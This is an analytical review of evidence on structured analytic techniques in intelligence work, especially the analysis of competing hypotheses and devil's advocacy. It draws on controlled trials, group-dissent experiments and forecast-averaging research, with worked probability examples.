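Coulthart also reviewed research on 12 core techniques, using a random sample of more than 2,000 studies, and found moderate to strong evidence for three of the techniques: ACH, brainstorming and devil's advocacy. More generally, Coulthart concluded that working face to face makes people less creative, that weighing evidence seems to matter more than looking for evidence against a hypothesis, and that conflict tends to improve analysis. An experiment supported the first two conclusions, but it is weak confirmation because it involved only 21 graduate students.

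These conclusions fit poorly with how agencies teach two of the three techniques. Structured brainstorming is usually a group discussion, and ACH favours the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. If the conclusions are right, analysts should write down ideas alone before they meet and give strong evidence more weight, whether it supports or contradicts a hypothesis. Later controlled trials have also been much less favourable to ACH.

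The evidence on devil's advocacy is also mixed. Artner and colleagues cite academic studies in which an advocate did not necessarily lead people to re-examine their assumptions, and sometimes made them more confident in the view they already preferred. Conflict may still improve analysis on average, but an advocate who is only playing a role may create less of it. Laboratory experiments have tested this possibility directly.

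### What practitioners think of the techniques

Many analysts approve of the techniques but do not use them. Coulthart and two colleagues later ran a small survey at a US fusion centre, an office where agencies share information about threats. Most of the analysts thought the techniques were useful, but not for them. They may have been right about their own jobs, since a technique designed for a long strategic paper may not suit a short bulletin. They may also have thought that other people needed more help avoiding bias than they did.

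In *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, the psychologists Mandel and Tetlock (2018) see this double standard in Richards Heuer, who devised ACH. When someone suggested testing the method in 2010, Heuer thought it was common sense that analysts do better if they begin with several hypotheses and look for evidence that contradicts them, and asked, "Do we really need an empirical analysis of these two points?" He added that he would be inclined to ignore any negative result from an experiment that did not exactly reproduce how intelligence agencies use ACH.

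Heuer's concern about realism was reasonable, and RAND's researchers similarly objected that most experiments had tested people working alone, although the techniques are meant to help groups. But no experiment can reproduce an agency exactly, so a strict version of Heuer's rule would let people dismiss any result unfavorable to the method.

Mandel and Tetlock argue that the techniques spread to other countries because influential people in powerful agencies endorsed them and nobody wanted to fall behind. They also worry that trainers warn analysts against overconfidence but hardly mention underconfidence, which some studies have found in real intelligence forecasts. Suppose analysts give a 70 percent chance to events that happen 85 percent of the time. If discussing alternatives leads them to say 60 percent instead, their average Brier score gets worse by 0.04, but a reviewer who gives credit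 for discussing alternatives would grade the report higher.

An analyst who uses no named technique may still think carefully. *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation* (Dhami, Belton and colleagues, 2024) summarises an earlier survey in which 113 analysts said how often they used various strategies. Trainers and managers had already labelled each strategy as deliberative or intuitive, but the analysts were not told the labels. At three of the six stages of their work, including processing data and communicating conclusions, the analysts reported using deliberative strategies more often than intuitive ones. At the other three, including interpreting results, where an analyst might be expected to compare explanations, they reported using both kinds about equally. Training and experience made little difference. People may not describe their own thinking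 accurately, but the survey gives no reason to assume that the third of Coulthart's analysts who never used the techniques were relying on intuition.

"Using a structured technique" may also mean different things in different countries. Borg and Gustafson (2025), in *Teaching Structured Analytic Techniques across Nations*, found that Americans treat the techniques as separate tools, while Europeans teach them as parts of a broader method. They conclude that research that ignores this difference gives a distorted picture of how well the techniques work. They also found that younger European analysts, who learned the techniques from the start, saw the value of a method based on social science. Much of their evidence comes from teaching, including the experience of Norwegian specialists and feedback from Ukrainian officers, so it shows more about how analysts receive the training than about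 whether their judgments improve.

Companies that analyse cyber threats use the same techniques. In a 2024 survey by SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, 83 percent of organisations said that threat intelligence had improved their security, but only 36 percent measured how effective their programme was. Frequent use of structured techniques had fallen from 31 percent.

Some former intelligence officers would judge the techniques by whether they produce insight, meaning a new understanding of a situation that the facts alone do not supply. They often see some value in the techniques but doubt that these can replace expertise and intuition. RAND's review did not test whether the techniques produce insight. A paper that lists four possible futures will score well for breadth even if every specialist already knew about all four. A better test would be to have experts list the possibilities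 they have in mind before they read the paper, and then check whether the paper contains a plausible one that they missed.

### Why a better report may not be a more accurate one

In *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?*, Riehle describes three ways to judge an intelligence report: whether it met the tradecraft standards, was accurate, and made a difference to a decision-maker. Riehle finds problems with all three. RAND's review used only the tradecraft standards, and an analyst can meet those and still be wrong.

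Even a difference in how well reports meet the standards may come from the analysts who wrote them. In a hypothetical group of 200 analysts who each write one report, suppose half are careful, and 80 percent of the careful analysts' reports are good, compared with 40 percent of the others'. Half of the careful analysts use a technique, but only a tenth of the others do. Even if the technique has no effect, 73 percent of the reports that use it will be good, compared with 54 percent of the rest. RAND's sample could contain a gap of this kind, and Coulthart's survey shows that users and non-users differ in their training and opinions.

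Finished reports also leave out some of the techniques' successes and failures. An assumptions check may persuade an analyst to abandon a bad draft or to drop a correct warning, and in either case there is no report to review. Under ODNI's directive, analysts "must consider alternative perspectives and contrary information", but an analyst may consider another explanation, reject it for good reasons and never mention it. RAND's researchers thought unreported use of techniques was unlikely in most of the CIA assessments, because almost all had notes on how the analysts had done the research. But the notes don't cover papers that the CIA never published.

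Artner and colleagues proposed a better test, using factual questions that were uncertain when the analysts wrote but have since been answered. For example, how well a secret foreign weapon performs may become clear once an army uses it in battle. Reviewers could compare the judgments of analysts who used a technique with those of analysts who did not, ideally after assigning the technique at random.

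Mandel and Tetlock point out that even a tiny reduction in the chance of a trillion-dollar mistake would justify spending millions of dollars on such research. A $10 million programme would pay for itself if it lowered that chance by 1 in 100,000.

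## Controlled tests of the analysis of competing hypotheses

Analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) is one of the few structured techniques that researchers have tested in randomised trials, though RAND's reviewers found no report that visibly used it. RAND's review did not measure accuracy, but researchers can do so in a trial when the case has a correct answer.

### The eight steps

Heuer described ACH in *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* as a "surprisingly effective, proven process". Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, list its steps:

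1. Identify all the plausible hypotheses, up to about seven.
2. List the evidence, including anything that should be there but is missing.
3. Draw a matrix with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence. Work along the rows, rating how consistent the evidence is with each hypothesis.
4. Remove evidence that fits every hypothesis equally well, and reconsider the hypotheses.
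5. Draw a tentative conclusion. The most likely hypothesis is the one with the least evidence against it.
6. Check whether the conclusion depends on a few items that could be wrong.
7. Report how likely each hypothesis is, not only the winner.
8. Name future events that would show the conclusion to be mistaken.

Analysts usually rate each pairing from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent), but only the negative ratings count in step 5. Heuer meant this rule to counter confirmation bias, the habit of looking for evidence that supports a favoured view and discounting the rest. The rule follows the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that evidence can refute a general law but never prove it. For example, one black swan refutes "all swans are white". But a single report rarely refutes a specific claim such as "this country is building a bomb", and reports in its favour do make it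 more likely.

### A matrix that gives the wrong answer

Suppose troops gather at a border, and an analyst has to judge whether the country is preparing to invade (H1) or holding an exercise (H2). The analyst has three independent pieces of evidence, with probabilities invented for this example.

| Evidence | Chance of seeing it if H1 is true | Chance of seeing it if H2 is true | Effect on the odds of H1 | Counts against |
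|---|---|---|---|---|
| The army has not called up reservists | 40% | 50% | × 0.8 | H1 |
| The president still plans a trip abroad | 72% | 90% | × 0.8 | H1 |
| Field hospitals have received fresh blood | 50% | 5% | × 10 | H2 |

Two items count against an invasion and one against an exercise, so counting inconsistencies favours the exercise. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, multiplies the odds by the ratio for each item. If the odds start even, the odds of an invasion become 0.8 × 0.8 × 10, or 6.4 to 1, which is a probability of about 86 percent.

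The analyst could rate the blood supplies "highly inconsistent" with an exercise, which would count double and produce a tie. One more weak item against an invasion would then put the exercise ahead again, although Bayes' rule would still put the chance of an invasion at 84 percent. Some software also weights items by credibility and relevance. *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020) used a version in which the strongest item counts eight times as much as the weakest. That version would give the right answer here if the analyst chose the right weights.

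A tally can match Bayes' rule exactly if it includes supporting evidence and scores each item as the logarithm of its likelihood ratio. The natural logarithms of 0.8, 0.8 and 10 add up to 1.86, which converts back to odds of 6.4 to 1.

The tally also leaves out how plausible each hypothesis was at the start. The National Research Council's *Intelligence Analysis for Tomorrow* (2011) includes this among its objections. If only 5 percent of such build-ups lead to an invasion, the same three items raise the chance to about 25 percent rather than 86 percent, but the ACH matrix would be identical in both cases.

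### Small trials of confirmation bias

In 2000, Robert Folker, a US Air Force sergeant, published a comparison of ACH with less formal approaches. The Federation of American Scientists' *Rethinking Intelligence Analysis* (2006) reports that he found a significant advantage for ACH. Later trials have not found that ACH makes judgments more accurate.

In 2008 Lehner and colleagues tested 24 people, half of them experienced analysts, on a case in which the evidence shifted towards a hypothesis it had at first contradicted. They measured bias by how closely people's confidence in their first view matched their ratings of whether later evidence supported it. ACH reduced this bias among the novices but not among the analysts, who were less biased to begin with. It didn't seem to make either group more willing to change hypotheses. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing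 hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, add that some people in the comparison group already knew ACH and may have used it. The trial is weak evidence for or against ACH because its 24 people were spread over four conditions.

Martha Whitesmith tested the version of ACH that the UK Cabinet Office teaches, using a scenario adapted from the intelligence on Iraq's weapons. ACH had no significant effect on confirmation bias or on order effects, in which the first or last items people read influence them too much. According to a reader's notes on Hypothes.is (2024), her participants were 7 British intelligence staff and 39 staff and students from King's College London. A trial of 46 people would miss a moderate benefit more than half the time, so this result is good evidence only against a large benefit.

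### Fifty British analysts

The most informative trial involved 50 British intelligence analysts with an average of 14 months' experience. Half, chosen at random, had a half-day of ACH training before the task, and the others had it afterwards. Each analyst read about a captured man from an imaginary region and judged which of four tribes he belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population (5, 20, 30 and 45 percent), whether the man had each of 12 traits, such as using social media, and how common each trait was in every tribe. If the traits are independent, Bayes' rule gives the four tribes probabilities of 8, 15, 46 and 31 percent, so the third tribe is the best answer.

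Dhami and colleagues examined the analysts' written work.

| What the analysts did | ACH group | No technique |
|---|---|---|
| Identified all 12 traits as relevant | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Considered how well the traits separated the tribes | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Used the tribes' shares of the population | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |
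| Chose the right tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Ranked all four tribes correctly | 1 of 25 | 2 of 16 |

(The smaller totals leave out analysts who did not write enough for the researchers to judge.)

ACH made people more thorough with the evidence, but no more likely to choose the right tribe. Both groups did only slightly better than the one in four expected from guessing. One likely reason is that few people in the ACH group used the population shares. The 12 traits alone point about equally to the first and third tribes, and only the shares show that the first is unlikely.

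Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami had analysed the same people's probabilities in 2018. An analyst's four probabilities should add up to 100 percent, but on average they added up to 154 percent without a technique and 177 percent with ACH. The average error for each tribe was 21 percentage points without a technique and 26 with ACH. Chance could explain both differences (p = 0.13 and 0.14), so the trial doesn't prove that ACH does harm. But the results are compatible with ACH increasing the error by up to 11 points or reducing it by up to 2, so any benefit on this task is probably too small to be useful.

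The ACH group was much better at judging which traits were informative. Its members' ratings had an average correlation of 0.68 with the traits' true usefulness, compared with 0.17 in the other group. In the other group, people who rated the traits well were also more accurate about the tribes, but in the ACH group they were hardly more accurate. ACH seems to have helped people judge the evidence but given them a poor rule for combining it.

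### Correcting and averaging the same answers

The researchers then tried to improve the answers by changing each analyst's percentages to the closest set that adds up to 100, and then averaging the corrected answers. For example, if an analyst gave the four tribes 20, 30, 40 and 30 percent, which adds up to 120, the corrected answers would be 15, 25, 35 and 25.

| Answer | Average error per tribe (percentage points) |
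|---|---|
| Random numbers | 33 |
| Analysts using ACH | 26 |
| Analysts using no technique | 21 |
| All 50 analysts, each corrected to total 100 percent | 15 |
| 25 percent for every tribe | 13.5 |
| Each tribe's share of the population | 9.5 |
| Average of all 50 corrected answers | 9 |

Correcting the totals reduced the analysts' average error from 23 points to 15, and averaging the estimates of all 50 analysts reduced it to 9. Averaging just three analysts' estimates gave most of the gain from averaging. After correction the two groups were almost equally accurate, so most of the ACH group's extra error came from totals that were too high.

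These gains are large mainly because the analysts started so badly. Someone who knew nothing and answered 25 percent for each tribe would have beaten the typical corrected analyst, and someone who only repeated the population shares would have almost matched the average of all 50 analysts. Averaging random numbers reduced their error by a similar amount. But averaging more analysts also put the tribes in a better order, and averaging more random numbers did not, so the analysts' answers did contain some shared knowledge.

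An agency that scores its forecasts can also correct them for underconfidence. Studies of Canadian intelligence analysts found that they were well calibrated but significantly underconfident, according to a review quoted on Hypothes.is. The agency can make each forecast more extreme, for example by raising its odds to a power chosen from past results. Squaring odds of 7 to 3 gives 49 to 9, so a forecast of 70 percent becomes 84 percent. The same formula would make overconfident analysts' forecasts worse, so the agency has to keep checking whether its analysts are underconfident.

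Giving more weight to analysts whose probabilities came closer to adding up did no better than a simple average in this trial, and Collins, Mandel and Karvetski (2023) found that such weighting sometimes reduces accuracy. There is less evidence about combining analysts' judgements in real intelligence work. In 2018 Stastny and Lehner reported that a classified prediction market, which combines many analysts' forecasts, had been substantially more accurate than conventional analysis. Mandel (2019), who favours such methods, advised readers to be somewhat sceptical of this result and of the idea that the wisdom of the crowd explained it.

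### Larger trials and less tidy evidence

*Improving Probability Judgment in Intelligence Analysis* (Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin, 2020) compared ACH with a technique based on Bayes' rule, using 147 Canadians acting as analysts. Neither technique made them more accurate, and ACH made their probabilities less coherent, meaning less consistent with rules such as the requirement that they add up to 100 percent. Correcting and averaging the probabilities again made them much more accurate.

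People using ACH in that experiment tended to treat two perfectly correlated clues as separate evidence, which is like counting a leak twice because two newspapers printed it. Making the overlap more obvious strengthened the tendency. Participants judged the case before and after using ACH, and the average of their judgments was more accurate before. The gap grew as the researchers averaged more people's judgments. This would happen if ACH pushed people towards the same mistake, because averaging removes random errors but not shared ones.

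Karvetski and Mandel made the evidence more like real intelligence. They asked 227 Canadian graduates to judge whether each of six graffiti suspects was a gang member or a street artist. The evidence consisted of a background check that used words such as "likely" and claims from two informants with NATO-style reliability ratings. The cases had no correct answers, so the researchers tested whether people's judgments were consistent with one another and with their own interpretation of the ratings.

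The six cases formed three pairs. Both cases in a pair had the same evidence but the two explanations were swapped, so a consistent person would give the same two probabilities in reverse order. People's answers departed from this by an average of 22 percentage points with ACH and 18 without it (p = 0.05). ACH did not significantly improve any of the other measures. Its users also gave too much weight to worthless evidence. A claim they considered equally likely to be true or false should have had no effect on their scores, but it affected them about a third as much as a certain one.

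Two other teams tried ACH on legal cases. In one study, summarised in a 2024 paper by Dhami and colleagues, Maegherman and colleagues asked 191 law students to investigate a suspect. Students trained in ACH and those who had only read about cognitive bias both chose more questions that could clear the suspect than incriminate him, and the two groups rated his guilt about equally. Only around a third of the ACH group said they had used the matrix.

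In the newest trial, Otzipka and Volbert asked 159 psychologists and psychology students in Germany to assess a child's allegation of sexual abuse. They told participants they had been hired by the defence, the accessory prosecution (which represents the alleged victim) or the court. Those hired by the defence emphasised evidence against the child's statement more than those hired by the accessory prosecution did. ACH did not significantly reduce this difference. But the comparison group followed the standard German method, which already requires experts to consider and try to refute alternative hypotheses, so the trial tested only whether the ACH matrix adds anything to that practice.

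The US research programme CREATE, which funded new tools to support analysts' reasoning, has not settled the question. In work for the programme, Stromer-Galley and colleagues tested a structured technique that had no matrix and counted supporting evidence, so their results are of little use for judging ACH itself.

### Opposite biases and random error

In 2018, Chang, Berdini, Mandel and Tetlock criticized structured techniques more broadly, arguing that most biases have an opposite, so a technique that pushes against one may cause the other. An analyst who is told to distrust supporting evidence, for example, might reject a true hypothesis. They also argued that splitting a judgment into many small steps adds random error, because the analyst must make an uncertain choice at each step. They called the failure to consider this error "noise neglect".

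The trials give little support to the first argument, mainly because people did not follow the rule that might have caused the opposite bias. Of the 25 analysts trained in ACH, only 5 relied just on evidence against each tribe, while 19 added up the evidence on both sides. They also listed about as many future signs that would confirm their conclusions (22) as signs that would contradict them (19), and another 27 that could do either.

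A better-supported problem is that many analysts don't have the bias ACH is meant to correct. In the comparison group, 16 of the 20 analysts whose method was clear had used evidence both for and against each tribe without being told to. Most of the 62 Dutch military analysts whom Dhami and colleagues tested showed no confirmation bias. In a companion experiment with 161 university staff and students, presenting the evidence in an ACH-style matrix did not reduce the bias, although turning the matrix on its side did. Analysts may now show little bias because Heuer's ideas have spread so widely, as defenders of ACH could argue, but that would still leave less for the technique to correct.

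The argument about random error is stronger. ACH doesn't define "consistent" precisely, so people with the same opinions can enter different scores. For example, three analysts might agree that five items count mildly against hypothesis A and that three stronger items count against B. They all give A a score of −5. If the first analyst scores each of the three stronger items at −2, B gets −6 and A wins. If the second scores two of them at −2 and one at −1, the hypotheses tie. If the third reserves −2 for extreme cases and scores all three at −1, B gets −3 and wins.

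The British analysts showed a similar pattern. Only 1 of 25 in the ACH group applied a scoring rule consistently to all the evidence, compared with 4 of the 9 in the other group whose scoring the researchers could check. The 22-point and 18-point gaps in the graffiti trial also fit this pattern. Both results are weak on their own, because the first depends on nine people and the second is a small difference. The ACH analysts whose conclusions did not match their matrices may also have had good reasons to overrule a bad tally.

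Random error adds directly to the Brier score. If a forecaster's probabilities vary at random around a sensible value with a standard deviation of 0.2, the score gets worse by 0.2², or 0.04. Averaging four people with independent errors reduces this to 0.01. Researchers who studied forecasting tournaments found that all three methods they examined improved forecasts partly by reducing random error. A technique that successfully removes bias can therefore still lower accuracy if it adds enough random error.

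### The case for the defence

Defenders of ACH can fairly object that these tasks were short and artificial. The British analysts received all four hypotheses and the exact probability of every clue, so the trial could not show whether ACH helps people think of a hypothesis they would have missed. It also did not test the CIA primer's claim that ACH is highly effective when there is a large amount of data, because it involved only 12 traits. The participants also worked alone, and the one group experiment that Dhami and colleagues describe had no comparison group, because all nine teams of three students used ACH.

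The researchers answer that real problems are harder, and that they see no reason to expect a technique that fails on an easy problem to help with a hard one. This is convincing for step 5, since a bad rule for combining evidence does not improve when the evidence gets worse. It is less convincing for the first two steps, because a checklist may be most useful when there is too much to remember.

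The defence that training was too brief is weaker. *Developing expert political judgment* (2016) reports that forecasters who had less than an hour of training improved their Brier scores by 6 to 11 percent in tournaments that ran for four years. Brief training has also helped intelligence analysts. In an experiment that Karvetski and Mandel describe, analysts gave probabilities for two explanations and then chose one. The share who always chose the explanation they had rated more likely rose from 53 percent to 83 percent after a short lesson in Bayesian reasoning. ACH has eight steps and may need more practice, but then its advocates should show how much practice people need before they become more accurate.

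Because compliance was poor, the trials are better evidence about ACH as people use it after ordinary training than about ACH as Heuer designed it. Army intelligence officers in an earlier study also resisted the method after repeated instruction. The scoring rule in a UK Ministry of Defence handbook differs from Heuer's too, adding up points for how likely the evidence would be under each hypothesis. Since Heuer's rule ignores useful evidence, some of these departures from his method may have made people more accurate.

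The best remaining argument for ACH is transparency. Heuer recommended it for controversial questions because it leaves an audit trail, and a reviewer who saw the invasion matrix could ask why fresh blood counted for no more than the president's travel plans. The audit trail is valuable even if the analyst's first answer is no better. But it has to record how the analyst reached the conclusion, and 9 of the 25 British analysts who used ACH reached a conclusion that did not match their matrix. An agency could ask analysts to explain any mismatch. It could also keep the matrix but have analysts enter the two probabilities for each piece of evidence, as in the invasion example, and let a computer do the multiplication. The reviewer could then check the inputs, although researchers would still have to test whether analysts can estimate those probabilities well enough.

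## Laboratory experiments on assigned and sincere dissent

In the controlled trials of ACH, analysts worked alone. Psychologists and management researchers have also experimented with groups, where they can keep an argument the same and change only who makes it and why. Some of these experiments measure what people think after hearing an objection, others what information they look for, and a few whether they reach the right answer. An objection can improve one of these outcomes without improving the others.

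### Devil's advocacy, structured debate and consensus

Much of the early research concerned business planning. Dialectical inquiry, studied since 1969, is a structured debate in which one side presents a plan and its assumptions, and the other builds a rival plan on opposite assumptions. A devil's advocate only criticises the plan. In the consensus approach, members discuss the problem openly until they can all accept a decision.

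In 1986 Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan compared the three methods in groups of MBA students working on a business case. Both conflict methods produced better recommendations than consensus and better statements of the assumptions behind them, and dialectical inquiry produced the best statements of assumptions. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied and more willing to accept their group's decision. Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989), in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, found the same differences in quality and acceptance among fast-rising middle managers, so the result is not limited to students.

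Conflict may work by helping groups make better use of what their members already know. Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision‐making*, compared each group's work with what its members had produced individually. Groups that used either conflict method did significantly better than their average member, but consensus groups did not. However, a group can do better than its average member without doing better than its best one, so a manager might do as well by asking the best analyst.

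It is less clear which conflict method is better. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro gave 25 groups a complicated planning task. Contrary to the 1986 result, the devil's advocacy groups stated better assumptions, but they took longer. Valacich and Schwenk's *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects* also favoured devil's advocacy, because those groups weighed more alternatives and made better choices. Fjermestad's *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making* (2019) reviewed 52 studies and found that experiments favour devil's advocacy while case and field studies favour dialectical inquiry. The experiments mostly used students and had no leader, whereas the field studies involved practising managers, so this disagreement may have little to do with the methods themselves.

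These results give less support to role play than they seem to. Many of the older experiments, which Schwenk pooled in a meta-analysis in 1990, compared a conflict method with an "expert" approach, in which people receive a plan and no criticism of it. Outperforming that approach shows only that some criticism is better than none. The quality ratings are also a limited measure, because a plan that lists more assumptions may earn a higher rating without being more likely to succeed. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) point out in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* that these techniques also impose an order on the discussion, which could help even if the disagreement did nothing.

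### The same objection from a believer and a role-player

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth ran two experiments comparing sincere dissenters with assigned ones, which she describes in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). In the first, four people sat at a table, separated by partitions, and communicated by computer. They had to agree on compensation for pain and suffering in an injury case, choosing from eight ranges that ran from "$1 to $75,000" to "over $525,000". Everyone started below $150,000, as Nemeth expected from earlier tests.

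Each participant then read messages that appeared to come from the other three but that the researchers had written in advance. Two of the three always agreed with the participant. The third either also agreed, sincerely argued for a high award, or argued for one because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The sincere dissenter and the devil's advocate made identical arguments.

Afterwards the participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter had the most thoughts of their own, rather than paraphrases of what they had read, and they considered both sides about equally. Those who had faced a devil's advocate had more thoughts supporting their original position. The experiment measured only thinking. There is no correct award for pain and suffering, so nobody can tell whether the people who defended a low one were wrong.

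In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) tested whether people discount a devil's advocate because they don't know what the advocate believes. Groups of four discussed a management problem for eight rounds, and an accomplice typed the same scripted objections in every group. In one condition, the accomplice was a sincere dissenter. In the other three conditions, the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate, and the group knew that the advocate privately disagreed with the script, knew that the advocate agreed with it, or didn't know the advocate's view. The participants then wrote as many solutions as they could. Only sincere dissent increased the number of solutions and made them more creative. The three kinds of advocate did not differ on any measure.

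The most interesting case is the devil's advocate who was known to believe the script. Listeners heard the same arguments from this advocate as from the sincere dissenter, and had the same reason to think that an intelligent person had reached the opposite conclusion. If they were only weighing evidence, they should have reacted to both in the same way. They did not, so the assignment itself seems to have weakened the objection. Nemeth suggests that role-playing shows no courage, and that people argue differently with someone they cannot hope to persuade, but the experiment did not test either explanation. If the finding holds in real organisations, a manager who learns that an officer disagrees should let the officer speak as a dissenter rather than appoint the officer devil's advocate.

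These results call for caution because listing more solutions does not necessarily mean forecasting more accurately. The script also prevented the advocate from replying to what people said, which a competent advocate would do. And finding no difference between the three advocates does not prove that they were equally useful.

Both experiments also came from Nemeth's group, and independent replications are hard to find. A CV on Grand Valley State University's website lists as in preparation a paper by Smith and Murray on whether assigned and authentic dissent produce equally divergent thinking. The closest published tests used different tasks and measures.

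### What information people look for

Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey tested 201 employees and managers from companies and public organisations in 2002. They formed groups of three in which either everyone favoured the same option or one person sincerely disagreed. Some groups of each kind used a devil's advocate. The researchers measured confirmation bias in each group's choice of further information.

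A real minority reduced this bias more than a devil's advocate did, partly because groups that disagreed were less confident and so had more reason to read the other side. This agrees with Nemeth's results, and the participants were working adults who actually talked to each other. The comparison is less strict, however, because a real minority brings its own arguments as well as its sincerity.

Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, used a similar design to study escalation, the habit of putting more money into a losing course of action. Groups of three made several decisions about how to divide money between two alternatives. Escalation fell in groups that had both a real disagreement and an assigned devil's advocate, possibly because the role made it easier for members who already disagreed to say so.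 General Wilson relied on the same idea in 1975 when he proposed that a devil's advocate at the CIA seek out real dissenters. But escalation is not always a mistake, since a project that has lost money may still be the best one available, and Greitemeyer and colleagues discuss whether the groups behaved rationally.

### Whether the group gets the right answer

To measure correctness, researchers often use a "hidden profile", a problem in which each member of a group has different facts and the best choice becomes clear only when they combine them. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues asked groups of three students to choose an airline pilot from four candidates. The best candidate had seven good points and three bad ones, and the others each had four good and six bad. But each student saw only six facts about each candidate. From those facts, the best candidate appeared to have three good points and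 three bad, and the others four good and two bad.

The students memorised their facts and wrote down a preference, and the researchers used the preferences to form the groups.

| Preferences before the discussion | Groups | Chose the best candidate |
|---|---|---|
| All three preferred the same wrong candidate | 28 | 2 (7%) |
| They disagreed, and nobody preferred the best candidate | 46 | 12 (26%) |
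| They disagreed, and one of them preferred the best candidate | 42 | 26 (62%) |
| Comparison groups in which everyone had all the facts | 19 | 19 (100%) |

Disagreement therefore helped even when every member was wrong. Groups that disagreed talked for 26 minutes on average, compared with 15 for the unanimous groups, and mentioned 71 percent of the facts instead of 54. They also learned more from one another. One unanimous group mentioned no facts because its members stopped talking once they found that they agreed.

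The size of the benefit from mistaken dissent is uncertain. The difference between 7 and 26 percent is 19 percentage points, but the results are compatible with anything from about 3 to 35 points. The benefit of having someone who favours the best candidate is clearer, at 36 points with a range of about 16 to 55. But the researchers could not randomly assign who favoured the best candidate, so those students may have differed from the rest in other ways.

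The more serious limitation is that the unanimous groups were always wrong, so dissent could not lead them away from a correct answer. It can do so in an intelligence agency whose mainline judgment is often right. Suppose the consensus is wrong on 20 questions out of 100, and dissent raises the success rate on those questions from 7 to 26 percent. That adds about 4 correct answers. If dissent also leads the group to abandon 5 percent of its 80 correct judgments, the group loses 4 correct answers, which cancels the gain.

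An earlier experiment found no benefit. In 1985 Stasser and Titus, who introduced the hidden profile, gave some groups facts meant to split them into two camps. These groups chose the best option 12 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for groups whose facts all pointed to the same wrong option. This result may be weaker evidence than it looks, because the method produced the intended pattern of preferences in at most 15 of 57 groups.

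The students in the 2006 experiment disagreed sincerely. Waddell, Roberto and Yoon (2013), in *Uncovering hidden profiles*, tested an assigned devil's advocate on the same kind of problem. Groups with an advocate made better decisions than groups that discussed the problem freely, but they also had more personal conflict, which could make a decision harder to carry out. Waddell and colleagues warn that the benefit may be smaller when the facts are harder to piece together. Klocke (2007), in *How to Improve Decision Making in Small Groups*, lists a 2006 experiment on an advocacy procedure among several attempts that failed to improve group decisions. The evidence that assigned dissent leads groups to correct answers is mixed.

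In Klocke's own experiment, some groups received training about one of two common mistakes: relying on facts that everyone already had, or favouring the option they had preferred at the start. The training made them discuss more facts and argue less one-sidedly, but their decisions were no better. Sincere dissent improved decisions only in groups that had no training. Across all the groups, accuracy depended on how each member judged the facts, not on how much the group talked. An agency that counts the alternatives raised in a meeting would therefore not be measuring how well each analyst judged the facts. *Group-level integrative complexity* (2020) reports that dissent led student groups to distinguish more perspectives in their reasoning, but this is not the same as choosing correctly, and the study had only 12 groups in each condition.

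Some simple methods have improved group decisions without a dissenter. Klocke lists experiments in which groups decided better after ranking all the options instead of picking one, learning who was the expert on what, or warming up by discussing a proposal that nearly all of them disliked. The warm-up was meant to make criticism normal, and it did not require anyone to pretend to disagree.

### Disagreeing with yourself

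A person can also argue against a view privately. In 1984 Lord, Lepper and Preston recruited students who supported or opposed the death penalty and showed them two studies, one suggesting that it deters murder and the other that it does not. People usually find fault with the study they dislike and become more convinced of what they already thought. Telling the students to be objective and unbiased did not prevent this. It helped to tell them to ask themselves, at each step, whether they would have judged the study's methods the same way if its results had been the opposite.

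A second experiment by the same researchers looked at how people test a guess about someone's personality. People tend to ask questions that would confirm the guess, and drawing their attention to the opposite possibility made them do this less. The two experiments measured how people evaluated and looked for evidence, not whether they reached the truth. But they suggest that a general warning about bias does so little because people who believe they are already being fair need a specific question that can show them they are not.

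In 2009, Herzog and Hertwig measured accuracy by asking 101 people to estimate the dates of 40 historical events, then to estimate each date again. They told half of the participants to assume that their first estimate was wrong, think of reasons why, decide whether those reasons made it too high or too low, and then answer again. For this group, averaging the two estimates reduced the typical error by about 4 percent. Averaging gained almost nothing for people who simply answered twice, and about 7 percent when the second estimate came from another person. In 2013, White and Antonakis asked whether the gain depends on how error is measured. Herzog and Hertwig defended their finding, but even if they are right, the gain is small.

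The average matters because the second answer is often no better than the first. If someone guesses 1750 and then 1830 for the date of an event that happened in 1800, the average is 1790, which is closer than either guess. If the second guess is 1700 instead, the average is 1725, which is farther off than the first guess. Averaging helps most when the two guesses fall on opposite sides of the truth, and looking for reasons to doubt the first answer makes this more likely.

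Nemeth distrusts role-playing but is more favourable to serious work of this kind. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, she describes investors who choose a stock, spend several days writing a memo on why the choice is wrong, and then have to defend the memo under questioning. She compares the exercise to "a clone of authentic dissent". The idea is plausible, but an anecdote about one company cannot show that the memos improved its investments.

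### When another voice helps

The gain from averaging depends on how similar the errors are. Suppose *n* people give equally good estimates that are too high as often as they are too low, so that there is no overall bias. Each estimate has an error variance (average squared error) of *V*, and the errors of any two people have a correlation of *r*. The average of the estimates then has an error variance of

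[*nV* + *n*(*n* − 1)*rV*] / *n*² = *V* × [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*] / *n*.

The first term in the brackets on the left is the people's separate errors, and the second is the overlap between each pair's errors. If *r* is 0, two estimates leave half of the original error variance. As *n* grows, the fraction that remains falls towards *r* but never below it.

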